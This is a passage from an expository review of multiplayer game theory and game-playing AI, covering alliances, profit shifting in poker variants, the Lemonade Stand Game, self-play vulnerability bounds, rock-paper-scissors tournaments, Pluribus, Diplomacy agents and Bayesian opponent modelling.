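Opponents can also harm a player on purpose. In the majority vote, suppose two players secretly toss one coin before each round and both pick the result. The third player, unable to predict the coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses ½ per round on average, while the other two gain ¼ each. This loss comes entirely from their coordination, since the third player would average 0 if the two tossed separate coins.

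In some games, opponents don't even need to coordinate to hold a player below an equal share. Ge and colleagues prove that in some symmetric zero-sum games, opponents with fixed, independent strategies can do this whatever the player does, even if the player knows those strategies perfectly. They find that securing an equal share in general requires that all the opponents play the same strategy and that this strategy not change too freely from round to round. If both conditions hold, an agent can learn the common strategy and copy it. Players with the same strategy in a symmetric game earn the same on average, so the agent gets an equal share.

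Ge and colleagues argue that the first condition applies to gaming platforms with many players. An agent that meets random members of a large population faces, on average, the same mixture of strategies in every seat. The condition is much less plausible when the same three players meet repeatedly.

### Shifting profit between opponents

A player can sometimes decide which of its opponents makes money, at no cost to itself. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) shows this in a version of the game where players 1 and 2 must check and player 3 may then bet one chip into a pot of 5. If player 3 bets, the others can each call or fold. At equilibrium, player 3 always bets with the Ace and sometimes bluffs with the Jack or Queen. Player 1 calls only with the Ace. Player 2 calls with the Ace and, if player 1 has folded, with the King.

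Suppose player 3 holds the Jack. The other two players can hold the remaining cards in six equally likely ways. A bluff wins the 5-chip pot in only one of them, when player 1 has the King and player 2 has the Queen. In the other five, someone calls and player 3 loses the 1-chip bet. The bluff therefore earns 0 on average, as does a bluff with the Queen, so bluffing more or less often does not change player 3's average winnings.

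The other players do. More bluffs mean that player 1 more often folds a King that would have won, while player 2 has more bluffs to catch. Let *B* be the sum of player 3's bluffing probabilities with the Jack and the Queen. Compared with hands in which nobody bets, the average profits are

−*B*/8 for player 1, −1/12 + *B*/8 for player 2, and 1/12 for player 3.

Any *B* from 1/3 to 2/5 gives an equilibrium. At 1/3, players 1 and 2 each lose 1/24 of a chip per hand. At 2/5, player 1 loses 1/20 and player 2 loses 1/30. Player 3 earns the same in both cases.

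If the players rotate seats, two of them can form an alliance and favour each other whenever one is in seat 3. Billingham finds that the player outside the alliance, when in seat 1, can move profit from player 3 to player 2 by calling with the King, and in some cases from player 2 to player 3 by calling with the Queen. These calls only redistribute profit within the alliance, because the outsider cannot reduce its own loss of 1/20. In seat 3, which it occupies a third of the time, the outsider can choose which of the other two to favour.

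This freedom also exists in the full three-player game. Szafron and colleagues found that player 2 can move up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from player 1 to player 3 by bluffing more, without changing its own result. In *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017), player 2 has this power in some equilibria and player 1 has it in another. The amounts are small, but this cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, because any profit one player gives up goes to the other.

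The same movement of profit undermines a technique that strong two-player programs rely on. These programs compute a full strategy in advance, called a *blueprint*, then improve it during the hand for the situation they have reached. In a two-player zero-sum game, the program can ensure an update is safe by checking that the opponent cannot gain more against the updated strategy than against the blueprint. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) shows why a similar check on each opponent fails with three players.

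In their example, every player gets 0 under the blueprint. The program then switches to an action that takes 1 point from player *j* and gives it to player *k*, leaving its own payoff unchanged. Player *j* could now gain 1 point by changing actions to avoid the loss, so the equilibrium gap rises from 0 to 1. But *j*'s best possible payoff is still 0, so a check on *j* misses the problem. Only a check on *k* detects it, because *k* now gets more than it did under the blueprint.

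Li and Huang therefore add up the excess gains of all the opponents, along with terms for other sources of error, to limit how much an update can raise the gap. Without such a check, updates raised the gap beyond a small tolerance in 80% of cases on three-player Kuhn poker and 12% on three-player Leduc poker. Their test caught every harmful update, but it is cautious, accepting 41% of the standard method's updates on Kuhn and 86% on Leduc. Passing the test also does not limit how much the program can lose if the other players change strategy, because the equilibrium gap does not measure that.

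### The Lemonade Stand Game

A series of Lemonade Stand Game competitions that began in December 2009 tested how programs cope with many equilibria and possible alliances. Each day for 100 days, three sellers simultaneously choose among twelve spots around a circular island, numbered like the hours on a clock. They cannot communicate. Customers go to the nearest stand, and a seller earns the sum of the distances to the next stand in each direction. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) gives an example with Alice at 3 o'clock, Candy at 6 and Bob at 10. The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5, so Alice earns 8, Candy 7 and Bob 9. If two sellers share a spot, they earn 6 each and the third earns 12. If all three share one, each earns 8. The total is always 24, so an equal share is 8.

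A seller can guarantee an average of only 6 points a day, the game's *safe value*. If two opponents sit opposite each other, they leave a gap of 6 on each side, and the third seller earns 6 whether it sits in a gap or shares a spot with one of them. The opponents split the remaining 18, an average of 9 each. A seller who picks a spot at random averages at least 6 whatever the others do, because when the gaps are unequal, it lands more often in the wider one, where it earns more. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, the safe value is the same as the equal share. Here it is 2 points a day lower.

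Equilibrium analysis offers little guidance. Even with one seller fixed at 12 o'clock, there are 53 equilibria in which nobody randomises, according to Sykulski, Chapman and colleagues, in *EA2*, which describes the winning program from the first competition. Combining them can be disastrous. Suppose each seller has in mind a different equilibrium in which the stands are four spots apart and everyone earns 8:

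| Equilibrium | Alice's spot | Bob's spot | Candy's spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's choice | **12** | 4 | 8 |
| Bob's choice | 5 | **1** | 9 |
| Candy's choice | 3 | 7 | **11** |

They end up at 12, 1 and 11. Alice is between the other two players and earns 2, the lowest payoff in the game, while the other two earn 11 each.

The easiest way to do well is to find a partner and sit opposite them. Sykulski and colleagues started from two simple types of player that make good partners. A Stick player stays in one place, and a Follow player moves to the spot opposite where another player was the day before, preferring a Stick player if there is one. The better type depends on the opponents:

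| Opponents | Stick earns | Follow earns | Random earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick and Follow | 7.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Stick and Random | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Follow and Random | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Two Stick | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Two Follow | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Two Random | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Their program, EA2, stayed in one place for the first five days. It then measured how close each opponent was to each type. The stick index of an opponent was

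*s* = −Σₖ *w*ₖ √*d*ₖ,

where *d*ₖ is how many spots the opponent moved on day *k*, and the weights *w*ₖ add up to 1 and shrink by a quarter for each day further back. An opponent who never moves scores 0, and one who moves four spots every day scores −2. The follow index used the same formula, but measured the distance to the spot opposite another player's previous location.

EA2 used these indices to choose a partner and a way of cooperating. If one opponent stayed still and the other was unpredictable, EA2 sat opposite the one that stayed still. If an opponent tended to follow, EA2 stayed put and waited for it to come. If an opponent was following the third player, and the third player kept moving, EA2 went to the third player's previous spot, so that the follower would end up opposite EA2 by mistake.

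The hardest case was when the two opponents had already paired up. EA2 then tried to break up the partnership by targeting the more flexible opponent. It first took the same position as the other opponent, which made sitting opposite that player less profitable, and later moved to a position that rewarded the target for moving away.

EA2 won with an average of 8.62 a day. Two programs tied for second: an entry from Yahoo! Research with 8.52, which stayed in one place until its earnings fell too low, and Rutgers University's RL3 with 8.51. The program that chose at random came last with 6.99, even though its strategy was part of an equilibrium and guaranteed the safe value, the best protection the game offers. Being predictable invites exploitation in two-player zero-sum games, but here it made a program easier to cooperate with.

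EA2 could not adapt to every pair of opponents. Sykulski and colleagues tested it against ten pairs, and it earned more than 8 against nine. It earned only 6.84 against the tenth, RL3 and the Yahoo! entry, because RL3 was quicker to sit opposite the stationary player and EA2 could not dislodge it.

By the second competition, in November 2010, almost every round had a partnership. Zinkevich and colleagues counted the rounds in which two players sat opposite each other, which they called stable cooperation. Random players would do this in 22.9% of rounds. The entrants did it in 67.6% in the first competition, in 2009, and 96.7% in the second. The 2009 figure leaves out one program that was too slow to run again. Counting only the rounds with cooperation would not have changed the ranking in either year.

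Two players can earn even more by sitting on either side of the third. If Candy stays at 2 o'clock while Alice and Bob take 1 and 3, Candy earns 2 and they earn 11 each. Candy can avoid this by moving into the large gap, but no move helps her against two players who sit opposite each other. At least one player earned less than 6 in 14.8% of rounds in the first competition and 1.6% in the second, compared with 41.7% for random players. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that surrounding a player this way may not have been worth losing the chance to form a stable partnership.

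The results show that programs by different designers can settle on an equilibrium without communicating. However, this game makes it unusually easy to signal an intention, since a player only has to stay still. The organisers had also told the entrants that a program that never moved had won a preliminary tournament against sophisticated ones. In 2011, they made the game harder by spreading the customers unevenly and changing the distribution each game. An entry from Rutgers won with a score of 50.4, and the runner-up scored 49.0. Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues (2012) explain in *A Framework for Modeling Population Strategies by Depth of Reasoning* that the winning program estimated how many steps ahead its opponents reasoned. Some players respond to where the stands are now, while others choose a spot that will score well after everyone else has responded.

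### When strategies from self-play are safe

Despite all these problems, self-play has produced programs that beat professionals at multiplayer poker. MacQueen and Wright looked for a property of games that would explain this. Their measure of safety is *vulnerability*, which is how far a player's payoff can fall when the other players differ from those it trained with:

Vulᵢ(σ, *S*) = *u*ᵢ(σ) − min over σ₋ᵢ′ in *S* of *u*ᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ′).

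Here σ is the strategy profile from training and *S* is the set of strategies from which the new opponents independently choose. The equilibrium gap measures what a player could gain by changing its own strategy, and vulnerability measures what it could lose when the others change theirs. In the majority vote, "everyone picks 0" has a gap of 0 and a vulnerability of 1.

A game called Offense-Defense shows how this happens. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or the other, and player 0 either relaxes or defends. If player 0 relaxes, it loses β to each player who attacks it, and if it defends, it loses nothing. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 is attacking player 0, player 1 takes β from player 2, and the same holds with their roles reversed. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out.

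Suppose player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other. This is an equilibrium in which everyone gets 0. If player 1 alone switched to attacking player 0, it would gain β from player 0 but lose β to player 2. Player 0 would still get 0 if it defended, because nobody is attacking it. But if players 1 and 2 both switch to attacking player 0, each takes β from it and loses nothing to the other. Player 0's vulnerability is therefore 2β, even though it could have guaranteed itself 0 by defending.

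Offense-Defense is a *constant-sum polymatrix game*. In such a game, every pair of players plays a two-player game, and a player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs in these games. Each player must use the same strategy in all of its games. The two players' payoffs in each game add up to a constant, which can be 0.

This structure removes the problem of lost correlation. Each part of a player's payoff depends on only one opponent, so whether the opponents coordinate makes no difference. When self-play reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players' separate strategies therefore always form a Nash equilibrium. But a player can still be vulnerable. In Offense-Defense, player 0's strategy was safe only because players 1 and 2 were occupied with each other. In the two-player game between players 0 and 1, player 1 would have attacked at once.

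MacQueen and Wright therefore add a second condition, *subgame stability*. An equilibrium is γ-subgame stable if no player could gain more than γ by deviating in any of the two-player games on its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player whose opponent can gain at most γ can lose at most γ. With *n* − 1 opponents, the total loss is at most (*n* − 1)γ. In Offense-Defense, γ is β and there are two opponents, so the bound is exactly 2β.

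Most real games do not split up into pairs. Let δ be the largest difference between any payoff in the real game and the corresponding payoff in some constant-sum polymatrix game. If the approximate equilibria of that polymatrix game are γ-subgame stable, the vulnerability of a strategy from self-play is at most

(*n* − 1)γ + 2δ.

The δ counts twice because the approximation can be wrong about both the payoff in training and the payoff against the new opponents.

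This guarantee covers any opponents, but it is often too demanding. MacQueen and Wright describe a simple card game that cannot be split into pairs, but can be split exactly if the option of folding a good card is removed. Players trained by self-play learn not to fold good cards, so that option should not matter. MacQueen and Wright therefore proved a second version of the bound that measures γ and δ only on strategies that self-play produces, but it protects only against opponents who also learned by self-play.

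They tested this version on three-player Leduc hold'em, which uses eight cards. Using CFR+, they trained 900 strategy profiles from random starting points, divided them into 30 sets of 30, and searched for a polymatrix game that fitted each set. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound on vulnerability of about 0.026 chips per hand, with an ante of 1 chip. They then measured the actual vulnerability by mixing players from different profiles within each set. It was around 0.01 chips per hand, and the bound was on average 2.5 times too high. The same method gave a bound of about 1 in the tiny version of Hanabi, where mixed players did lose the whole payoff.

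MacQueen and Wright conjecture that in multiplayer Texas hold'em, as in Leduc, good players keep to a part of the game that is close to a set of two-player contests. That would explain why self-play works there without a general guarantee, but the game is too large for them to check the conjecture. The Leduc experiment is a favourable test, because all the players used the same algorithm and their strategies were fairly similar. On a scale where 0 means identical play and 1 means no overlap, the two most different profiles in a set were typically about 0.22 apart. The set with the most varied profiles also had the highest vulnerability, and opponents from independent designers would probably vary more.

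## How do equilibrium strategies fare against mixed fields of opponents?

Most of the evidence comes from tournaments between independently designed programs and from matches between programs and people. The results depend heavily on who took part.

### Rock-paper-scissors with 43 programs

Around 2000, Darse Billings ran two competitions for programs that play rock-paper-scissors. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. The programs had access to every earlier move in the match but not to their opponent's identity. Entrants knew that the field would include some deliberately weak programs.

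*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) turned 43 of these programs into a benchmark. Some are trivial, such as one that always plays rock and one that takes its moves from the digits of pi. Others count the opponent's moves or search for patterns in them. The researchers ran every program against every other and recorded each one's average score and its largest loss to any single opponent.

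| Program | Average score per 1,000 rounds | Worst loss within the field |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 |
| Phasenbott | 232.2 | 111.7 |
| Uniform random | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always rock | −610.1 | 1,000 |

Uniform play, the equilibrium strategy, ranks 27th of 43 programs on average score. It rises to 17th if we subtract each program's worst loss from its average, because many programs with higher averages lose heavily to at least one opponent. Greenberg ranks first on both measures.

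A program's worst loss covers only opponents in the field, so it understates how exploitable the program is. Lanctot and colleagues also trained learning algorithms to beat each program. The average worst loss was 316 within the field and 420 against the trained opponents. Someone who set out to beat Greenberg could probably win more than 3.6 points from it.

### How Iocaine Powder and Greenberg work

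Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, has several ways of predicting the opponent's next move. One counts how often the opponent has played each move. Others compare stretches of six different lengths to find earlier points in the match that resemble the current one, then check what the opponent did next. Another guesses at random.

Iocaine Powder derives six candidate moves from each prediction. If it predicts rock, the obvious reply is paper, but an opponent who expects paper will play scissors, so the second candidate is rock. An opponent who expects rock will play paper, so the third is scissors. One more step leads back to paper. To get the other three candidates, Iocaine Powder predicts its own next move as the opponent might, works out how the opponent would respond, and applies the same reasoning. It then plays the candidate that would have done best so far.

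The random guess limits losses. If an opponent anticipates all the other predictions, their records turn negative, and random play, with a record near 0, becomes the best option. This probably explains why Iocaine Powder loses so little to any program in the field. Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, which won the second competition, uses the same design with more predictors and better history matching.

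These methods work because the other programs are predictable. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each program's next move. Its accuracy for the competition entries ranged from 48% to 94%, compared with about 33% for a random player. When they trained a network on 30 programs and tested it on games among the other 13, it was still right 56% of the time. Programs by different designers evidently share some patterns of play, so a predictor can be useful against an opponent it was not trained on.

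### Learned agents in the same field

Lanctot and colleagues then tested learning agents against the 43 programs. The method behind DeepNash, the Stratego agent, scored around 0 and lost 20 to 40 points to its worst opponent, as an equilibrium method should. Most standard reinforcement-learning agents that trained against copies of themselves averaged no more than 18, and some did far worse.

Of the agents that trained only by self-play, the best used regret minimization to choose among simple rules, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one. It averaged 165, with a worst loss of 16. The researchers also gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the history of moves, asked it to predict the opponent's next move, and played the move that beats the prediction. This averaged 201, with a worst loss of 46.

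An agent that trained against the 43 programs and a copy of itself averaged 258, with a worst loss of 11, but it was tested against the same programs it had trained against. In a related experiment, agents that trained against 33 of the programs scored 120 to 130 against the ten they had not met, compared with 220 for agents that trained and played against the full field.

The language model's results show how much a ranking can depend on a few weak opponents. The model earned about two thirds of its total winnings against six of the 43 programs, including the one that always plays rock and one that cycles through the three moves. It lost on average to 15 others, including Greenberg and Iocaine Powder, and would have ranked below uniform play in a field of only those 15.

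Uniform play also holds up against stronger programs. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) presents a way of prompting language models to make properly random choices. A model prompted this way had an average score close to 0 against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs, even though they could see the full history and the model could not.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the players' code. In each of 20 iterations, the model wrote a program to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. The most successful single program averaged 238 against the benchmark field and would have ranked third, between Iocaine Powder and Phasenbott. It combines the votes of 32 predictors, weighting each by the fifth power of its recent score, so doubling a predictor's score multiplies its weight by 32.

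The version of the method with the smallest worst loss, 25, averaged only 50. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs drop out of the mixture as training continues, so later programs learn to be safe against strong opponents but gain little from learning to exploit weak ones.

### Equilibrium play that profits from mistakes

In poker, equilibrium play profits from some of its opponents' mistakes. Hennes and colleagues measured how much in 100-hand matches of two-player Leduc hold'em. The field consisted of an equilibrium strategy, a player who always calls and a player who always folds when facing a bet. Gemini wrote the programs that make up the adaptive strategy in this table, and an evolutionary search improved them.

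| Strategy | Against equilibrium | Against always call | Against always fold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 |
| Adaptive code | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |

The adaptive code comes first only because it wins so much against the player who always calls. Without that player, the equilibrium strategy would lead in any mixture of the other two. In a field of equilibrium players and constant callers, the adaptive code would lead if more than about one opponent in twelve always called. Real opponents are rarely this extreme, so adapting would probably gain less against them than it did in this experiment. But the experiment also shows that an equilibrium strategy can win more from some weak players than an adaptive one does.

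### Three-player hold'em

An equilibrium strategy has no performance guarantee with three players, so tournament results matter more. In *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*, Abou Risk and Szafron (2010) were the first to report using CFR for a large multiplayer game. The game was three-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10²⁴ states.

Their strategies were equilibrium strategies only in that they came from an equilibrium-finding algorithm. Even in three-player Leduc, after 100 million iterations of the original CFR, each player could still gain between 0.11 and 0.13 antes per hand by deviating. In hold'em, the researchers could not measure this gain.

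The researchers had to simplify the game drastically to fit it into memory. One program, PR2, classified its hand in each betting round only as above or below average, but it kept the classifications from earlier rounds. Another, IR16, sorted hands into 16 groups but did not keep the groups from earlier rounds. The main opponent was Poki, the 2008 competition champion, which models its opponents and simulates the rest of the hand.

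Abou Risk and Szafron ran two tournaments with seven programs each. The first included three programs that ignored their cards. One always called, one always raised, and the third, Probe, did each half the time. The second tournament left these out and added four variants of PR2 and IR16. The scores are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | With crude programs | Without crude programs |
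|---|---|---|
| PR2 | 530 (1st) | −47 (6th) |
| IR16 | 341 (2nd) | 57 (1st) |
| Poki | 327 (4th) | −72 (7th) |

PR2 was the best at winning from crude players and among the worst against competent ones. Almost half of its lead over IR16 in the first tournament came from just two opponents, Probe and the program that always raised. PR2 won 734 from them, while IR16 lost 636. Neither PR2 nor IR16 was adapting, so this difference came only from how their fixed strategies happened to interact with two strange opponents.

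Half to two thirds of hands become two-player contests before the first shared cards appear. The new variants in the second tournament took advantage of this by switching to a strategy that CFR had computed for two players once a player had folded. This improved PR2, whose best variant scored 8, but IR16 did slightly better without it. The added strategies relied on rough guesses about which cards the remaining players would hold, which may be why they did not help IR16, the stronger program.

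IR16 and its best variant then came first and second in the 2009 computer poker competition, which had seven programs from five teams. They won both the ranking by total winnings and the ranking that repeatedly eliminates the last-placed program. IR16 won an average of 319 from other teams' programs, more than five times its score in the researchers' own tournament without crude players. Much of that margin probably came from playing weak opponents.

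### An exact equilibrium against student programs

In 2018, Ganzfried and colleagues raised the same concern about the poker competitions. The field was small, and nobody knew its quality or how close the winning strategies were to an equilibrium. They therefore tested an exact equilibrium strategy in three-player Kuhn poker, from the family that Szafron and colleagues had found to be the most robust.

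The opponents were ten programs from a class project. The programs used neural networks, opponent modelling, hand-written rules and CFR. The researchers left out an eleventh program because it was very slow. Every group of three played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six possible seating orders, with the same cards dealt in every order to reduce the effect of luck.

The equilibrium agent finished first with a payoff of 281,000 chips. The best student program won 254,000, and the next two won 232,000 and 225,000. Each agent played 8.1 million hands across 45 pairs of opponents, so the winner earned about 0.035 chips per hand. Its lead over the runner-up was about 10 chips per 3,000-hand match.

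Luck in the cards is unlikely to explain the lead, since over that many hands it should move a total by less than 0.1 in these units. The makeup of the field is a more serious concern, because one program lost 9.56, about 60% of all the losses. The ranking therefore depended largely on how much each of the others won from that program, and a field without it might have had a different winner. The published totals also add up to −1.77, although wins and losses in poker should cancel out. The paper does not explain this difference, which is larger than the winner's lead.

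The experiment shows that an equilibrium strategy can win against varied opponents in a game where no theorem guarantees its performance. A second equilibrium strategy, from the other end of the range that Szafron and colleagues recommended, also scored 2.81, which is some evidence that the choice between equilibria need not matter much. But ten programs from one class are a small sample of the ways people might play, and Ganzfried and colleagues call for more extensive experiments. An adaptive agent later beat these equilibrium strategies in the same game.

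### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm (2019) built Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit hold'em, the most popular form of poker. They argued that no solution concept is convincing enough to serve as the goal with more than two players, and aimed instead to beat elite players consistently. Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents. Brown and Sandholm considered adaptation too risky, because an opponent can change strategy at any time, and too slow, because existing methods needed too many hands to learn from.

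A version of CFR that samples hands produced Pluribus's blueprint strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first betting round and then searches for a better strategy as the hand continues.

Pluribus searches only a limited distance ahead, so it needs an assumption about how everyone will play after that. If it assumed a single fixed strategy, it could settle on something predictable, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, which an equilibrium opponent would not punish. Pluribus instead lets each player choose among four continuations: the blueprint and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. A one-sided strategy does badly against at least one of these, so the search tends to produce a balanced one.

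The researchers tested Pluribus in two ways. In the first, five professionals at a time played against one copy. According to Carnegie Mellon University, 13 professionals, each with more than $1 million in poker winnings, took part over 10,000 hands. They split $50,000 based on their results, and kept the same aliases throughout so they could learn one another's habits.

Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, after a correction that removes some of the luck. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* calls this a very high win rate. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so the average was just under two standard errors above 0. Pluribus was therefore probably better than this group, but its margin is very uncertain.

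In the second test, one professional at a time played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Pluribus won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, and by 25 against Ferguson alone. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this game, also played 5,000 hands, and *SpinGPT* notes that he finished roughly even.

When one human plays five copies of Pluribus, the human is in the position of a player deviating from a strategy profile, so a steady profit would have revealed an equilibrium gap. None of the three humans found such a gap in 5,000 hands. When one copy plays five humans, it faces opponents unlike those it trained with, which tests its vulnerability. Pluribus passed both tests, but neither shows whether a program that adapted to the humans would have won more from them.

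Theory partly explains its success. Brown and Sandholm note that CFR learns to avoid any action that is always worse than some alternative, in games with any number of players. But Ganzfried and colleagues point out that full Texas hold'em has very few such actions.

A more recent multiplayer test was less decisive. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports on Solly, a program for Liar's Poker, in which players bid on the digits in everyone's hidden hands. Against elite players, Solly won 48% and 55% of 100 hands in two versions of the two-player game. With two humans at the table, its average score was 0.17 per hand with a standard error of 0.15, which is too uncertain to show that it was ahead.

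### Diplomacy and human conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at once. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if its order matches that attack exactly, so players who want to cooperate have to anticipate each other. In the *no-press* version, players can communicate only through their moves. If nobody wins, a player with *C*ᵢ centres scores *C*ᵢ² / Σⱼ *C*ⱼ², so seven equally good players average 1/7, or 14.3%.

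Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. On each turn, DORA approximates an equilibrium among a limited set of promising orders, using a neural network to judge the resulting positions. They first tested it on a two-player version, France against Austria, where it scored 87% in 26 games against top human players. Even there, DORA's play was far from an equilibrium, since a program trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of their games. The human players could practise against DORA before the match but did not find these weaknesses.

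In the seven-player game, the researchers compared DORA with two agents that had learned from human games. SearchBot, an earlier program, imitates human play and uses regret minimization to improve its next move. The other, which we call the human-based agent, learned to judge positions through self-play, but a network trained on human games still suggested its orders. The table shows the average score of one copy of the row agent against six copies of the column agent.

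| One copy | Six DORA | Six SearchBot | Six human-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | – | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| SearchBot | 1.1% | – | 0.5% |
| Human-based | 3.2% | 36.3% | – |

In the first column, neither of the other agents scores more than 3.2% against six copies of DORA. But DORA also scores below an equal share when it plays alone against six copies of another agent. Its strategy works well among players who share its conventions about whom to support and where to attack, and it meets such players only in self-play. Two separately trained copies of DORA also did badly against each other. One scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% in the reverse match. The human-based agent, by contrast, did very well against six copies of SearchBot, whose conventions were also human.

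### Anchoring the search to human play

Starting from human games is not enough by itself, because self-play gradually drifts away from human conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, prevented this by penalizing unhuman moves throughout training and play. Each player in the search maximises

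*u*ᵢ(π) − λ *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where π is the strategy profile, τᵢ is a fixed model of how humans would play in player *i*'s position, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. After many iterations, the probability of an action *a* is approximately proportional to

τᵢ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

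where *Q*(*a*) is the action's average payoff in the search.

Suppose humans choose order A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but B is worth 5 percentage points more. The search chooses B about 15% of the time with λ = 0.1, about 94% of the time with λ = 0.01, and practically always with λ = 0.0001. Lowering λ therefore shifts the player it describes from following habit to mostly maximising their score.

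The resulting agent, Diplodocus, uses a low λ itself so that it plays to win, but models the other players as humans of varying skill by giving them a range of λ values. The researchers trained two versions, called Low and High after the smaller of the two λ values used to train each. For comparison, they also trained BRBot to approximate a best response to the model of human play.

They tested all of these first in games among programs, with the seven seats filled at random, and then in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 tournament games had one program and six anonymous people.

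| Agent | Score among programs | Score among humans | Rank among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1st |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3rd |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6th |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32nd |

The ranks are among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and are based on a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength. DORA did about as well as an average player. BRBot, which did not try to find an equilibrium, did much better, so a good model of how people play helped more here than equilibrium search without one.

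The evidence for combining the two is weaker than the ranking suggests. Each program played only 50 games against humans, and the standard errors for Diplodocus and BRBot are about 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament alone does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, or show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Diplodocus has a much clearer advantage over BRBot in the games among programs, where the standard errors are about 1 point.

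Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all picked one of the two versions of Diplodocus as the strongest. They also chose one of these versions as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. Both versions use the same model of human play for every opponent, so neither learns about individual players.

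## How can an agent infer its opponents' strategies from their play?

An agent can start with a general model of how its opponents play and revise it for each opponent after every round, which Diplodocus does not do. Most methods revise the model with Bayes' rule and assume that opponents' strategies are fixed, so they offer no guarantee against an opponent who adapts to the agent.

### Counting actions

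Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played rock six times, paper twice and scissors twice. The raw frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but ten rounds are little evidence. After a single round, raw frequencies would imply that the opponent always plays the same action. A Bayesian agent avoids this by starting with a *prior*, a probability distribution over all the strategies the opponent might have. The usual choice is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which gives the strategy (*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) a density proportional to

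*x*₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × *x*ₖ^(αₖ − 1).

The numbers α₁ to αₖ work like counts of past actions. If they are all 1, every strategy is equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the probability of the observed actions, which raises the counts from 1, 1 and 1 to 7, 3 and 3. The updated distribution, called the *posterior*, is also a Dirichlet distribution. Its mean is each count divided by the total, which gives 7/13 for rock, 3/13 for paper and 3/13 for scissors. Against that strategy, paper earns an average of 7/13 − 3/13 = 4/13 of a point a round, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 4/13.

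Given its beliefs about which strategies an opponent might be using, an agent can maximize its expected payoff in the next round by playing a best response to the mean of those strategies, weighted by their probabilities. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) prove in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that a strategy earns the same on average against a distribution over opponents' strategies as against the mean of that distribution. For example, an opponent who is equally likely to be someone who always plays rock or always plays paper is equivalent, for the next round, to one who tosses a coin between the two.

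Ganzfried and Sun also show that small errors in the opponent model cause only small errors in estimated payoffs. If every estimated probability is within δ of the true one, the agent's estimate of any strategy's payoff is off by at most *MN*δ, where *M* is the largest payoff and *N* is the number of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, probability errors of 0.01 can change the estimate by at most 0.03.

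This procedure is fictitious play with some counts added at the start. Against a static opponent, the estimate approaches the true strategy as rounds accumulate. Ganzfried notes that it also works with several opponents who act independently, and in games like chess if the agent keeps separate counts for each position. It would work in poker too if everyone showed their cards after every hand.

### What a hidden card does to the count

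Ganzfried and Sun use a small betting game to show what happens when players don't show their cards. The opponent receives a King or a Jack with equal probability, while the agent always has a Queen. The opponent makes a big bet of $10 or a small bet of $1, and the agent calls or folds. Say the agent starts with these counts:

| Opponent's card | Big bets | Small bets |
|---|---|---|
| King | 10 | 3 |
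| Jack | 4 | 9 |

The agent estimates that the opponent bets big with a Jack 4/13 of the time, or 0.308. The opponent now makes a big bet and the agent does not see the card. If it was a Jack, the estimate should rise to 5/14, or 0.357. If it was a King, the estimate should stay where it was. Since a big bet is more typical of a King, the probability that the card was a Jack is 4/14. The correct new estimate is therefore

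4/14 × 5/14 + 10/14 × 4/13 = 0.322.

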